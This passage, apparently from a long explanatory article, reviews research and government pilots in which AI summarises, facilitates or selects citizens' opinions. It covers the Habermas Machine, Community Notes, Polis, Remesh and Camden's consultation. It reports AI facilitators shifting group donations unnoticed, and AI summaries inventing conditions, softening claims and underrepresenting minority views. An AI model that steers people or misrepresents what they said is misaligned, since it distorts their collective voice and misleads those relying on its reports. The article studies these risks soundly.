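This control rules out a simple explanation, but it is a poor substitute for a conversation because the participants couldn't answer one another and wrote no critiques. It is also unclear whether a machine was necessary. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds in which a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, views converged to a similar degree. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the effect may come from this kind of mediation, whoever writes the statement.

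If the machine's statements do change people's opinions, they may push them towards the machine's own biases. This worry is greatest for the virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move. One system wrote the statements for every group, so shared arguments or a shared bias in the statements could have caused these shifts.

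The researchers therefore calculated what share of each group's statements lay on the "agree" side of its median opinion. Groups with more of these statements did not reliably move further towards agreement. The article concludes that the shifts were "not attributable to biases in the AI", which is too strong. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one twice that size. Comparing groups also can't detect a bias that affected them all equally. The test uses position scores, so it would miss the effect of a persuasive new reason that didn't change a statement's position.

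### Trials with newer models

A more recent trial, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), found steering of this kind in decisions about real money. In groups of three, 879 people divided donations among charities. The AI facilitated their live chat and, unlike the Habermas Machine, did not write statements for a vote. One of the trial's two studies compared three leading models, and the other compared different facilitation strategies with no facilitation.

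The facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, but participants consistently preferred discussions with a facilitator. They mainly cited inclusiveness, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred.

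The result weakens any argument that a statement is close to people's opinions because they accept it. People can sincerely approve of a process that is shifting their decision, and a high approval rating does not show that the shift is happening.

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) uses closeness to people's opinions to guide the writing. A model drafted compromises between two people's proposals for making a place safer or more welcoming. The researchers measured how similar a draft was to each proposal in its empathic content, and gave the model the scores so that it could balance them. Human raters strongly preferred the compromises written with this feedback.

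Balance has the same weakness as a single position score, because a draft can be equally similar to two proposals without containing any idea from either. Here too, participants judged compromises that a machine wrote in different ways, so the results don't show how they would have judged a compromise they wrote themselves.

### Does it matter who people think wrote it?

The participants in the UK endorsed the statements even though they knew an algorithm had written them. People react less favorably when researchers only describe such a process to them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent the German population. Each read descriptions of six tasks in organizing a public deliberation, three performed by people and three by AI, and then rated their interest in taking part and the quality they would expect.

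AI lowered interest by about 0.15 standard deviations and expected quality by about 0.22. Both effects are small, but people disliked AI for some of the tasks that matter most for group statements, including summarizing contributions and aggregating opinions. They accepted it as readily as a human for fact-checking. AI had little or no negative effect on respondents who saw large benefits in it, or few risks.

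Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest the two results may differ because their respondents only imagined the AI, while the participants in the UK had used it. Both results can be true. Google DeepMind paid its participants, so their approval is little evidence of who would volunteer for a real process. If people who distrust AI stay away, the remaining participants may endorse a statement that represents a narrower group than it appears to.

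Experiments that vary the label on a text separate the effect of its wording from the effect of who people think wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people identical messages about a policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a policy expert had, and some nothing about its author. Most participants believed the label, but the messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whatever the label, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about three points between groups, so the study could have missed a smaller one.

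*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which a bot joined some of the ten-minute group discussions and asked whether members had considered a particular argument. The researchers presented the bot as an ordinary participant, a moderator, an AI participant or an AI moderator. It widened the range of arguments even when they disclosed that it was an AI.

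But the supposed author of a text seems to matter more when the text speaks for somebody. A group statement beginning "We believe" depends on people accepting it as theirs, whereas a good argument is good whoever makes it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Korean participants in groups of three seniors and one junior. In one condition, an AI rephrased the junior member's views and passed them on. The seniors discounted these messages because they seemed non-human, and the juniors felt ignored. The juniors participated more than without the AI but felt less safe and less satisfied.

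*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a similar reluctance in mixed groups of people and AI agents that had to agree on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they judged to be AI, though the gap shrank when agents made up a large part of the group. These judgments were the participants' own guesses, so odd wording may have caused both the guesses and the reluctance.

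None of these designs quite matches the town's situation. A closer test would give several groups the same statement, telling some that a machine drafted it and others that one of their own members did.

People may also want to hear from each other directly. In the experiment on losers' consent, Fulay and colleagues told everyone that an AI model had generated the policy proposals from participants' interviews. Those who explored other people's experiences still rated the process as more legitimate, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with, and seeing differences sometimes drew attention to divisions.

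### AI that asks questions

An AI can also help people before they make a group decision, without writing anything on their behalf. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the US, in 391 groups of three. After reading a neutral introduction to a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, knew and assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy in a text chat without an AI.

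The researchers scored each relevant message on seven criteria, including how well it justified a position and how respectfully it treated counterarguments. About 62 per cent of the groups prepared by the chatbot scored above the median video group. Written questions produced no detectable improvement. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed at the start.

| | Chatbot | Written questions | Video |
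|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change from start to finish, on a 7-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The chatbot had more effect on when people reconsidered their opinions than on how far they moved overall. Total movement was similar across conditions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone. The direction of change did not differ between conditions either. This is more reassuring, because a chatbot could steer people without making them move further.

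Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot reported a better understanding of the other side's reasons than either of the other groups, but afterwards the difference was no longer significant. The quality scores also need some caution, because the same model produced the questions and scored the messages, and its scores may favour the kind of reasoning its questions encourage. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

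Even the groups that had only watched a video converged once they talked, whereas the people in the UK who read one another's opinions without replying did not. The two trials used different measures and topics, but the contrast suggests that the control group in the Habermas Machine trial understates what people can achieve by talking without a mediator.

In this design, every argument in the discussion comes from a participant, although the chatbot's questions can introduce ideas. For example, it might ask Alan whether lessons should be a condition for voting, but he can say no before that condition appears in anyone's text. The discussion doesn't produce a group statement, so if the town council needs one, the five residents still have to write it or choose among texts that somebody else has written.

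## Checking AI summaries against the opinions they summarize

The position scores in the Habermas Machine study could not detect a condition in the group statement that nobody had proposed. To find one, someone has to compare each claim in the statement with what people wrote. This is much easier for some kinds of summary than others.

Extractive summaries copy sentences from the originals, as the stitched text did in the invented town, while abstractive summaries put the originals into new words, as the Habermas Machine's statements do. A text search can confirm that every sentence in an extractive summary comes from the originals, but the summary can still mislead by omitting or misplacing sentences. An abstractive summary can mislead in the same ways, and it can also include a claim that no participant made. A text search won't identify the invented claim, because the accurate sentences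 don't match anyone's wording either.

### Ratings of 750 summaries

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 people in the US for their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions required taking a side, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries, which covered varying numbers of opinions.

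Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, six people per summary. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected their perspective, how informative and how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The judges rated summaries of other people's opinions, so a high rating for representativeness means that a judge recognized a view like their own in the summary. These ratings test whether a summary covers the range of views, but they would not catch an invented claim, especially one the judge agreed with.

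Zhu and colleagues also tried to automate the judging. They gave ordinary language models the same summaries and the same judges' opinions, but the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones never exceeded 0.4. They then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 80 per cent of the human judgements. On the remaining 20 per cent, its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ones, so they account for a little under a quarter of the variation. That is too little to trust its score for a single summary, although averages over thousands of scores are steadier.

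The researchers used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. When converted to the five-point scale, the best model's scores averaged about 4.0 across the four criteria and the worst model's about 3.4. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

### Minority opinions

For a case study on minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US and counted those who answered yes as the minority.

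Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. On tariffs, the gap reached 0.08 on DeliberationJudge's scale, or about 0.6 points out of five. On the AI question, it was about 0.02, or 0.2 points. The researchers attribute the larger gap on tariffs to minority opinions making up a smaller share of the opinions on that topic.

The pattern is consistent, but it has several possible explanations. People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority. DeliberationJudge produced these scores, and it may be less accurate for unusual opinions. The models' prompt called for an overall summary and included nothing about minority views, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. A summary that gives each view space in proportion to how common it is will also give less space to rare ones.

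The evidence on input order is weaker. Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to the order of the opinions among their findings, but their detailed analysis covers other factors, such as the number of opinions, the topic and the size of the model.

Simpler automatic scores are unlikely to reveal when a summary leaves out minority views. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) notes that many studies measure shared words or similar meaning because human evaluation is hard to scale. But a summary can resemble the opinions as a whole and still suppress minority views, as *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier research.

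### Invented, over-general and softened claims

Readers can also learn little from coverage ratings about what a model has added or changed. Research from 2026 examines these changes more directly, though much of it concerns medicine, finance or essays rather than public input.

In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system to analyse 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on a planned consumer law. A model identified the topics in each response and had to support every topic with an exact quotation. An automatic check, which allowed for small differences, found 99.1 per cent of the 20,951 quotations in the source text. The model may have invented or altered the rest, nearly 190 quotations, although it was instructed not to paraphrase.

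A topic label may not fit a quotation even if the quotation is genuine. For example, the model used the labels "Payment Processor Censorship" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Bertaglia and colleagues regard these as near-duplicates, but censorship is a stronger charge than pressure. The researchers leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) examined AI summaries of clinical trials and found that their main fault was unsupported claims. The summaries scored lowest on this of six measures of faithfulness, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 3. Only one person scored the 51 pairs of summaries, and trial reports are very different from opinions, so we can't use this score to estimate how often group statements contain invented claims.

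A summary can also make a claim false by leaving out the claim's limits. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives a finance example in which use of a digital service rises 12 per cent among retail clients in one region during one quarter. A summary might report the rise without the region, the clients or the quarter. In the town, the sentence "Leila would accept a lower voting age" is wrong in the same way, because Leila accepted it only for local elections.

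Softening is harder to spot. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) checks whether a model summarizing documents with possibly false or controversial claims keeps each claim at its original strength or weakens, corrects or avoids it. The study attributes these silent changes to alignment training. Even a correction can be a fault in a summary of opinions. If a model changes Ruth's "Sixteen-year-olds who work pay tax" to "Some working sixteen-year-olds may pay tax", the new sentence may be more accurate, but it no longer gives Ruth's argument.

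*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models increased positive language by 37 to 54 per cent when they revised essays, and concluded that they recast even critical arguments in more optimistic terms. But negative language also rose by 24 to 38 per cent, so the revised essays were more emotional overall, not simply milder.

Models can also describe the same opinions differently without inventing anything. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock to accept food benefits. On average, each model correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 93 to 96 per cent of the time. But when the models could name the main arguments freely, one found an average of 137 different themes and another found 237.

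Some of the difference between models' themes is only vocabulary. When Najera and colleagues supplied a fixed list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared, but they argue that the list suppressed those disagreements without resolving them. An official who reads one model's themes may not realize that another model would have organized the same comments differently.

### A traceability test

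To check a group statement for additions, a reader can trace each of its claims to the participants' texts. *ReLay* (2026) does something similar for medical summaries, splitting them into small claims and marking each as totally, partially or not supported by the source. A group statement needs different labels because its claims can draw on several people. The test has four steps:

1. Split the statement into claims, keeping every condition, reason and time limit.
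2. For each claim, find the participants' sentences that come closest to it.
3. Label the claim as stated, implied, combined or new.
4. Record anyone who wrote something that conflicts with it.

A claim is *stated* if one participant made it, in whatever words, and *implied* if it follows from what one participant wrote. It is *combined* if it needs sentences from two or more people to support it, and *new* if the participants' texts don't support it even when taken together.

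The AI wrote this statement for the town: "We support votes for 16- and 17-year-olds in council elections, provided they have completed a school course on how local government works. The age for general elections should stay at 18 until we know how many of them vote."

| Claim | Closest sentence | Label | Who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16- and 17-year-olds should have a vote in council elections. | Priya: "Let them vote in council elections" | Stated | Tomasz |
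| They may vote only if they have completed a school course on local government. | Alan: "Schools should teach how councils and parliament work, whatever happens to the voting age." | New | Alan |
| The age for general elections should stay at 18 for now. | Priya: "Leave general elections as they are." | Stated | Ruth |
| It should stay there until turnout is known. | Leila: "Let's see how many turn up before we go any further." | Implied | Ruth |

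The course condition is the only new claim, and it contradicts the sentence closest to it. If the statement had proposed both votes in council elections and lessons for everyone, that proposal would have been combined from Priya's and Alan's texts.

The word "we" needs a separate check. Ruth, Priya and Leila wrote something that supports votes in council elections, but Tomasz opposed this and Alan took no position on the age. The texts are therefore enough to justify "three of us", but the group would have to vote to justify "we".

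The check should also run from the opinions to the statement, to find omissions. Otherwise, a statement could pass perfectly by repeating one resident's text and ignoring the other four. This statement includes Priya's and Leila's proposals but nobody's reasons. It doesn't mention tax, the influence of parents, buses and parks, or how little most 16-year-olds know about councils. It also leaves out Alan's request for lessons about parliament.

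### Hard cases

The result depends heavily on how the reader splits the sentences. Suppose a careless reader divides the first sentence into "16- and 17-year-olds should vote in council elections" and "They should take a school course on local government". Priya stated the first and Alan's sentence implies the second, so both pass. But the split removed the word "provided", which had introduced a new rule by making the course a condition of voting. The links between reasons and claims need the same care. In the stitched text, every sentence about tax and council elections came from a resident, but no resident had offered the tax argument as a reason for votes in council elections only.

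A compromise figure causes a different problem. Suppose Ruth wants to spend £2,000 on the lessons, Alan wants £10,000, and the statement proposes £6,000. The figure is the midpoint of their proposals, but neither of them supported it, and it might be too much for Ruth and too little for what Alan has in mind. The safest label is "new", with a note of the two proposals it lies between. If Ruth had instead written "at least £2,000" and Alan "no more than £10,000", the range would be combined from their texts, but the choice of £6,000 within it would still be new.

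Combined claims can also have less support than their parts. Suppose Ruth, Priya and Leila want votes in council elections, while Alan, Tomasz and Leila want compulsory lessons. Each proposal has three supporters out of five, but only Leila supports both. In general, if shares a and b of a group support two claims, the share that supports both may be as low as:

> a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

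If two claims each have 60 per cent support, as few as 20 per cent of people may support both. If a statement makes five claims with 80 per cent support each, there may be nobody who agrees with all of it. The label "combined" should therefore come with the names or number of people who support each part, and only asking people about the whole statement can establish how many support it.

Readers will sometimes disagree about labels. One might object that "until we know how many of them vote" suggests a later reduction for general elections, which Priya never offered. A model could do the labelling, and a result from medicine is encouraging. In a check of 77 claims, the AI judge in *ReLay* agreed with the majority of three medical annotators 90.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But at that rate, a statement with four claims has only about a two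 in three chance of getting all four labels right, assuming errors are independent. Agreement fell to 60 per cent when the question was whether a summary reinforced a bias.

Participants can resolve some of these cases themselves if the supporting sentences appear beside the statement. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarizes what people said at council meetings and cites the original comments. After using it, 46 per cent of 72 participants agreed that their voice is heard in local government, up from 28 per cent, but they were no more likely to believe that public comments influence council decisions. Misleading citations could make people feel heard just as well as accurate ones, so whether citations improve accuracy depends on people opening the sources.

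### Choosing human texts without rewriting them

If the residents choose Priya's text unchanged, every claim in it is one she stated, so there is no need to trace claims back to the opinions. This is the clearest advantage of selection over generation. But the texts that aren't selected are left out of the group statement entirely, and the picking rule determines which texts are left out.

Suppose 60 people approve texts A and B, which make nearly the same point, and another 40 approve only text C. A list of the two most approved texts would contain A and B. People wrote both texts, but the list includes nothing that the other 40 people approve. If the list contained A and C instead, every person would approve at least one text on it.

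*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared such rules using data from Remesh, an online platform where participants write answers and vote on some of each other's. Between 105 and 307 people in the US answered each of six questions about protest, and a model predicted the votes they had not cast. People counted as unrepresented if they approved none of the selected opinions.

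| Rule | What it does well | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most approved opinions | Finds opinions that many people like | Often represents people no better than a random choice, and picks similar opinions |
| Pick opinions with support in every political group (bridging) | Finds the most agreement across groups | Leaves more people unrepresented than proportional rules do, and needs data on political leanings |
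| Cover the widest range of opinions | Includes distinct views with little repetition | Does not guarantee a place for large groups |
| Give each large like-minded group an opinion (justified representation) | Leaves few people unrepresented when the list is short | Finds less agreement across groups than bridging, and may pick similar opinions |

Hafid and colleagues also designed a rule that combines proportional representation with diversity. It usually represented the most people when the list had only two or three opinions. The opinions it selected overlapped little but had less cross-group agreement than those selected by bridging, and no rule was best on every measure.

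The results were similar on data from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, whose questions included whether to lower the voting age to 16. The one exception was that when a rule could pick only one opinion, picking the most approved one left the fewest people unrepresented. Hafid and colleagues call this unexpected, but it follows from their measure, because with a single opinion the unrepresented are the people who don't approve of it.

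That exception matters for group statements because a group usually publishes only one. A list can give the 40 people their own entry, but a single selected text covers both sides only if its writer happened to describe both. A newly written statement could report that 60 people want one thing and 40 another. Generation can therefore represent disagreement better, provided that the writer includes both sides. Hafid and colleagues excluded rewritten summaries from their study, while Zhu and colleagues tested only rewritten ones, so their results can't show which approach loses more minority opinions.

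### Thousands of opinions

Machine summaries would save the most work in large consultations. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI could replace the teams of people who now read, sort and condense thousands of contributions, but they consider it hard to do this while preserving minority views. Their concern draws partly on the study Pei and Pentland co-wrote with Zhu and colleagues.

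Checking a summary takes much longer as the number of opinions grows. A checker can show that a claim appears in the opinions by finding one sentence that states it, but has to search all of them to show that no one stated it. Reading a thousand opinions of 65 words each, the average length in the Habermas Machine study, would take more than four hours at 250 words a minute.

Traceability also becomes less informative as groups grow. Suppose 1 person in 200 would propose making a school course a condition for voting. The chance that somebody in a group of five proposes it is only 2.5 per cent, so the label "stated" would be meaningful. Among 1,000 people the chance is over 99 per cent, and a model could find a real quotation to support almost any position. At that scale, the test has to count how many people support each claim and how many oppose it.

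Some opinions may never reach the model. Bertaglia and colleagues' system skipped paragraphs that looked like noise, and its filter handled tables and short formulaic statements badly, even when they had real content. The system recorded everything it skipped. A checker would need that record because no later step can restore a missing opinion.

Tessler and colleagues treat this as a problem of scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research about how people can supervise work they can't easily check. They also warn that a system built to win approval from a very large group may produce short, bland statements. One remedy they suggest is training a model to criticize summaries, and they cite an experiment in which such criticism helped people find more flaws. In the town, a critic could point out that Alan's sentence contradicts the course condition. A person can check that objection in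 seconds but can't see which errors the critic has missed, and a critic similar to the model that wrote the summary may miss the same errors.

Their other remedy is to merge statements in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the people at each table would agree on a statement. The system would then merge these statements ten at a time, and finally merge the ten results into one. People could inspect the text at every level without having to compare more than ten texts with any one summary.

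Staging makes each check easier, but it can lose minority views. Suppose 30 per cent of the residents want to keep the voting age at 18 and the organizers assign seats at random. That side would have a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If every statement reflected the majority view in its group, the minority's view would almost certainly vanish at the next stage. An unlucky or deliberate seating plan could also let a minority win. Only 216 of the 1,000 residents would be enough to control the final text if six sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters.

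These figures assume that each statement leaves out the minority's views, which the Habermas Machine's statements did not do on average. But even when each statement is written carefully, the meaning can change over three stages. Leila's "I could live with a lower age" might become "some support", then "support", then "strong support", and each step would look like a fair paraphrase of the last. A checker would therefore have to compare the text at every stage with the original opinions, and keep a count of the people who made each claim. The final statement could then include the 300 residents who wanted to keep the age at 18, even if they had been in the minority at nearly every table.

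## Public platforms that select or rewrite participants' words

The easiest way to keep a consultation of thousands of people traceable is to leave their sentences unchanged, as the online platform Polis has done since 2014. Other platforms rewrite part of what participants contribute. On the social network X, a single AI program now writes more than half of the fact-checking notes that the public sees.

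### Polis

Polis participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short comments. Revel and Pénigaud recount that Taiwan used Polis to collect opinions on how to regulate Uber. The software reduces each person's votes to a position on a few axes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the participants into groups. Its bridging rule favours comments that get high agreement in every group.

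To estimate how likely a group is to agree with a comment, Polis adds one to the number of members who agreed and two to the number who voted. This keeps a comment with a single vote from scoring 100 per cent. (The formula in Revel and Pénigaud's article has the one and the two the other way round, which would put a unanimous group above 100 per cent.) Multiplying the groups' estimates gives a score for the comment. Suppose the invented town holds a larger consultation, and the software finds one group of 60 people and another of 20:

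| Comment | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age for every election. | 57 of 60 | 3 of 20 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Let them vote in council elections first. | 39 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 0.41 |

The first comment has more supporters, but the second scores higher because most of the smaller group likes it too.

People write all of this text. Participants vote on the original comments and can vote against any they dislike. The organizers have influence before the vote, when they moderate the comments, and after it, when somebody has to write up the results. Colin Megill, who launched Polis, has described the moderation as labour-intensive and the results as "information-dense". Few officials will read the comments from a consultation as large as the one Polis hosted in Finland in 2024, which Bertelsmann Stiftung reports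 had over 18,000 participants.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built tools that use a language model to sort comments into topics and draft a summary that refers back to the comments. Votes on the comments don't apply to the summary, since people who approved a comment haven't approved the sentence that paraphrases it. The tools give the summary to the conversation's organizer, so participants can reject it, or learn that a machine wrote it, only if the organizer arranges that.

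### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note under the post if people who usually disagree find it helpful. A note is a claim about a post and isn't written on the raters' behalf, so it isn't quite a group statement, but its standing depends on their approval. X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can study how real voters rate machine-written text.

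The scoring formula treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

> predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program adjusts all these quantities until the sums match the actual ratings as closely as possible, and people who rate alike get similar viewpoints. It is not given labels for who is on the left or the right. Only the note's helpfulness counts towards whether it is shown.

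For example, suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the first two parts add up to 0.2 for everyone, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Note A averages 0.9 from the +1 side and 0.1 from the −1 side, which fits a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of 0.4. Note B averages 0.7 from both sides, which fits a helpfulness of 0.5 and no slant. If nine out of ten of note A's raters come from the +1 side, its plain average is 0.82, compared with 0.7 for note B. Note B still scores higher on helpfulness, because the formula attributes most of note A's popularity to who rated it.

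This makes it harder for one camp to get a note shown by turning up in large numbers. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a separate filter can also hold back a note that most raters liked if the support came mainly from one side. Revel and Pénigaud raise the more basic concern that the calculation seems to sort people into opposed camps even when their votes show no such split.

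### Collective Constitutional AI

Approved comments rarely form a usable document, so somebody usually edits them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes a case in which people did the editing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to draft a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers filtered the statements, merged similar ones and reworded them to suit the training method, in which a model compares two possible answers. In an invented example, "The AI should be honest" would have to become "Choose the response that is more honest".

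Even that small change alters the meaning, from ruling out a dishonest answer to accepting the less dishonest of two. Merging claims is riskier, because the combined claim can have less support than its parts.

Participants voted on the statements but not on the finished principles, so they couldn't reject a bad merger of statements. Anthropic published the public's constitution, which at least lets outsiders examine the result. A label for AI-written text would not have helped, because the researchers made these changes themselves.

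### Remesh

Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, gives part of the editing to a model and then returns to the participants. Revel and Pénigaud describe a version from 2024:

1. Participants write opinions and vote on a sample of them, and a model predicts the missing votes.
2. The software picks opinions with support across demographic groups that the organizers have defined.
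3. A language model condenses the chosen opinions into new statements.
4. Experts review the statements.
5. Participants vote on the statements and rank them.

In the last step, participants vote on the rewritten text, which Anthropic's participants did not get to do. Each person has also seen a sample of the original opinions, but may not have read the ones behind a given statement. Revel and Pénigaud mention experts who check the model's wording, but they do not mention any label showing participants which words are the model's.

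The predicted votes are reportedly right 75 to 80 per cent of the time. If 100 people each vote on 10 of 100 opinions, the model predicts the other 9,000 votes and, at that rate, gets between 1,800 and 2,250 of them wrong. Random errors would largely cancel out when the software adds up the votes, but systematic errors could change which opinions reach the language model.

A statement can rank high on bridging even if most people don't approve of it. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve one statement, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve another. The second counts as more bridging because its lower approval rate is 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the first. If the parties are the same size, about two-thirds of people don't approve of the second statement. A group statement that put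 "We believe" before that text would be wrong about most of the group, even though a participant wrote the text.

### The Waves trial in Camden

When Camden Council (2025) launched a consultation on adult social care in the London borough, it promised to "use the power of AI". The consultation was the first test of Waves, a €1 million programme led by the think tank Demos. The council later reported in *Who Cares?* (2026) that AI had played a minor role.

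More than 1,200 residents used Remesh to submit 2,235 priorities for care and vote on a random selection of each other's. But the council decided not to use the platform's predicted votes or its findings about consensus, because the provider had not resolved the council's technical questions. The project team analysed the data with help from colleagues in social care. The priorities became ten themes, and the council wrote a short description of each.

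A panel of 41 residents then ranked the themes and proposed 142 actions, which staff cut to 71 by removing repetition. The panel held some of its discussions on PSi, an audio platform with built-in AI analysis. Staff had to check that analysis by hand. They also found the ranking of the 71 actions premature, because discussions on the platform were limited to ten minutes each. Residents could also ask questions of KnowMore, a generative AI tool that answered from a fixed set of trusted documents, but hardly anyone did.

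Thirty panel members returned for the final phase, held on Zoom. They drafted and revised a set of "expectations" of five parties, including the council, care workers and central government. They had agreed that 73 per cent support would count as consensus, and support for the five areas ranged from 83 to 97 per cent. The council published results by area, so a reader can't tell whether any of the 28 expectations had much less support than the rest.

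The panel could therefore amend or reject the final text. Neither of the council's reports describes any of that text as AI-written. Over 550 residents commented on a written summary of the findings halfway through the process, but the wider public had less control than the panel because only the panel voted at the end.

Human editing made some wording hard to trace here too. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) prints a summary next to each expectation. The summary on unpaid carers includes a request that the council make sure carers' assessments consider both emotional and physical wellbeing, but the expectation beside it doesn't mention assessments. The panel may have added the request while revising the text, or an official may have added it while tidying up, but the published table doesn't show which.

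Participants' satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether everyone contributed. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, between 83 and 93 per cent of the panel agreed that they'd had opportunities to share their ideas in discussions without a human facilitator. Yet one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word". People who have the opportunity to speak may not take it, and a group statement will then leave out their views even though nobody removed them.

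The trial is good evidence about what goes wrong in practice, such as immature analysis tools and discussions that are too short. It can't show whether residents wrote better expectations than a model would have, because no second panel received AI drafts. Such a panel might also have voted 83 to 97 per cent in favour. In a paper for its cabinet, also called *We Care* (2026), the council concluded that it still prefers in-person or hybrid participation to fully digital methods and wants open-source tools where possible.

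### Other government cases

Camden's detailed account of its failures is unusual and useful. The broadest collection of cases is OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), the joint study behind Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief. It finds that governments mostly adopt these tools through pilots or one-off projects. The researchers found the cases through desk research, which is less likely to turn up pilots that councils quietly abandoned. The chapter on the cases, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, acknowledges that its findings don't generalize to other uses.

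In a 2024 consultation in Cambridge in the UK, an AI tool helped officials analyse written responses and cut the time needed by about half, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. This saving doesn't show that the analysis was accurate, since a tool that missed a tenth of the objections could save just as much time. To find out whether the tool missed any, somebody would have to read the responses without it and compare the results. It also matters whether respondents could see and challenge the analysis, but the brief account of the case doesn't cover this.

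The OECD recommends that governments be transparent about their use of AI in public participation. A label on the final report would cover only part of the process, because citizens may also use AI to draft their contributions. The OECD sees a role for such help, for instance for people who would otherwise hesitate to write, but warns that AI should not replace the variety of citizens' opinions. If many residents use the same model, officials may receive a thousand comments with much the same wording, and even an accurate summary will overstate how much the residents agree.

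### When AI merges the notes

AI was first used in Community Notes to edit volunteers' notes. In *Supernotes*, De and Baxter (2024) had a language model read the notes that volunteers had proposed for a post and write many merged versions. A second model then estimated how likely a varied set of raters would be to find each version helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) calls these simulated raters a "synthetic jury". The highest-scoring version became the Supernote.

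This is close to the first half of a Habermas Machine round, with a jury in place of the simulated election. In an experiment on 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2 per cent of the time. They also found Supernotes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries of the same notes, so choosing among the drafts seems to have made them more helpful.

The Supernote had an advantage over each volunteer's note because it could draw on everything the volunteers had found. The participants also judged the quality of the notes, so a merged note can win even if it drops the point that one of the volunteers cared about most.

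### When AI writes the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models should write X's notes, while only people rate them. X now lets outside developers enroll programs as "AI Note Writers", and the first started in September 2025.

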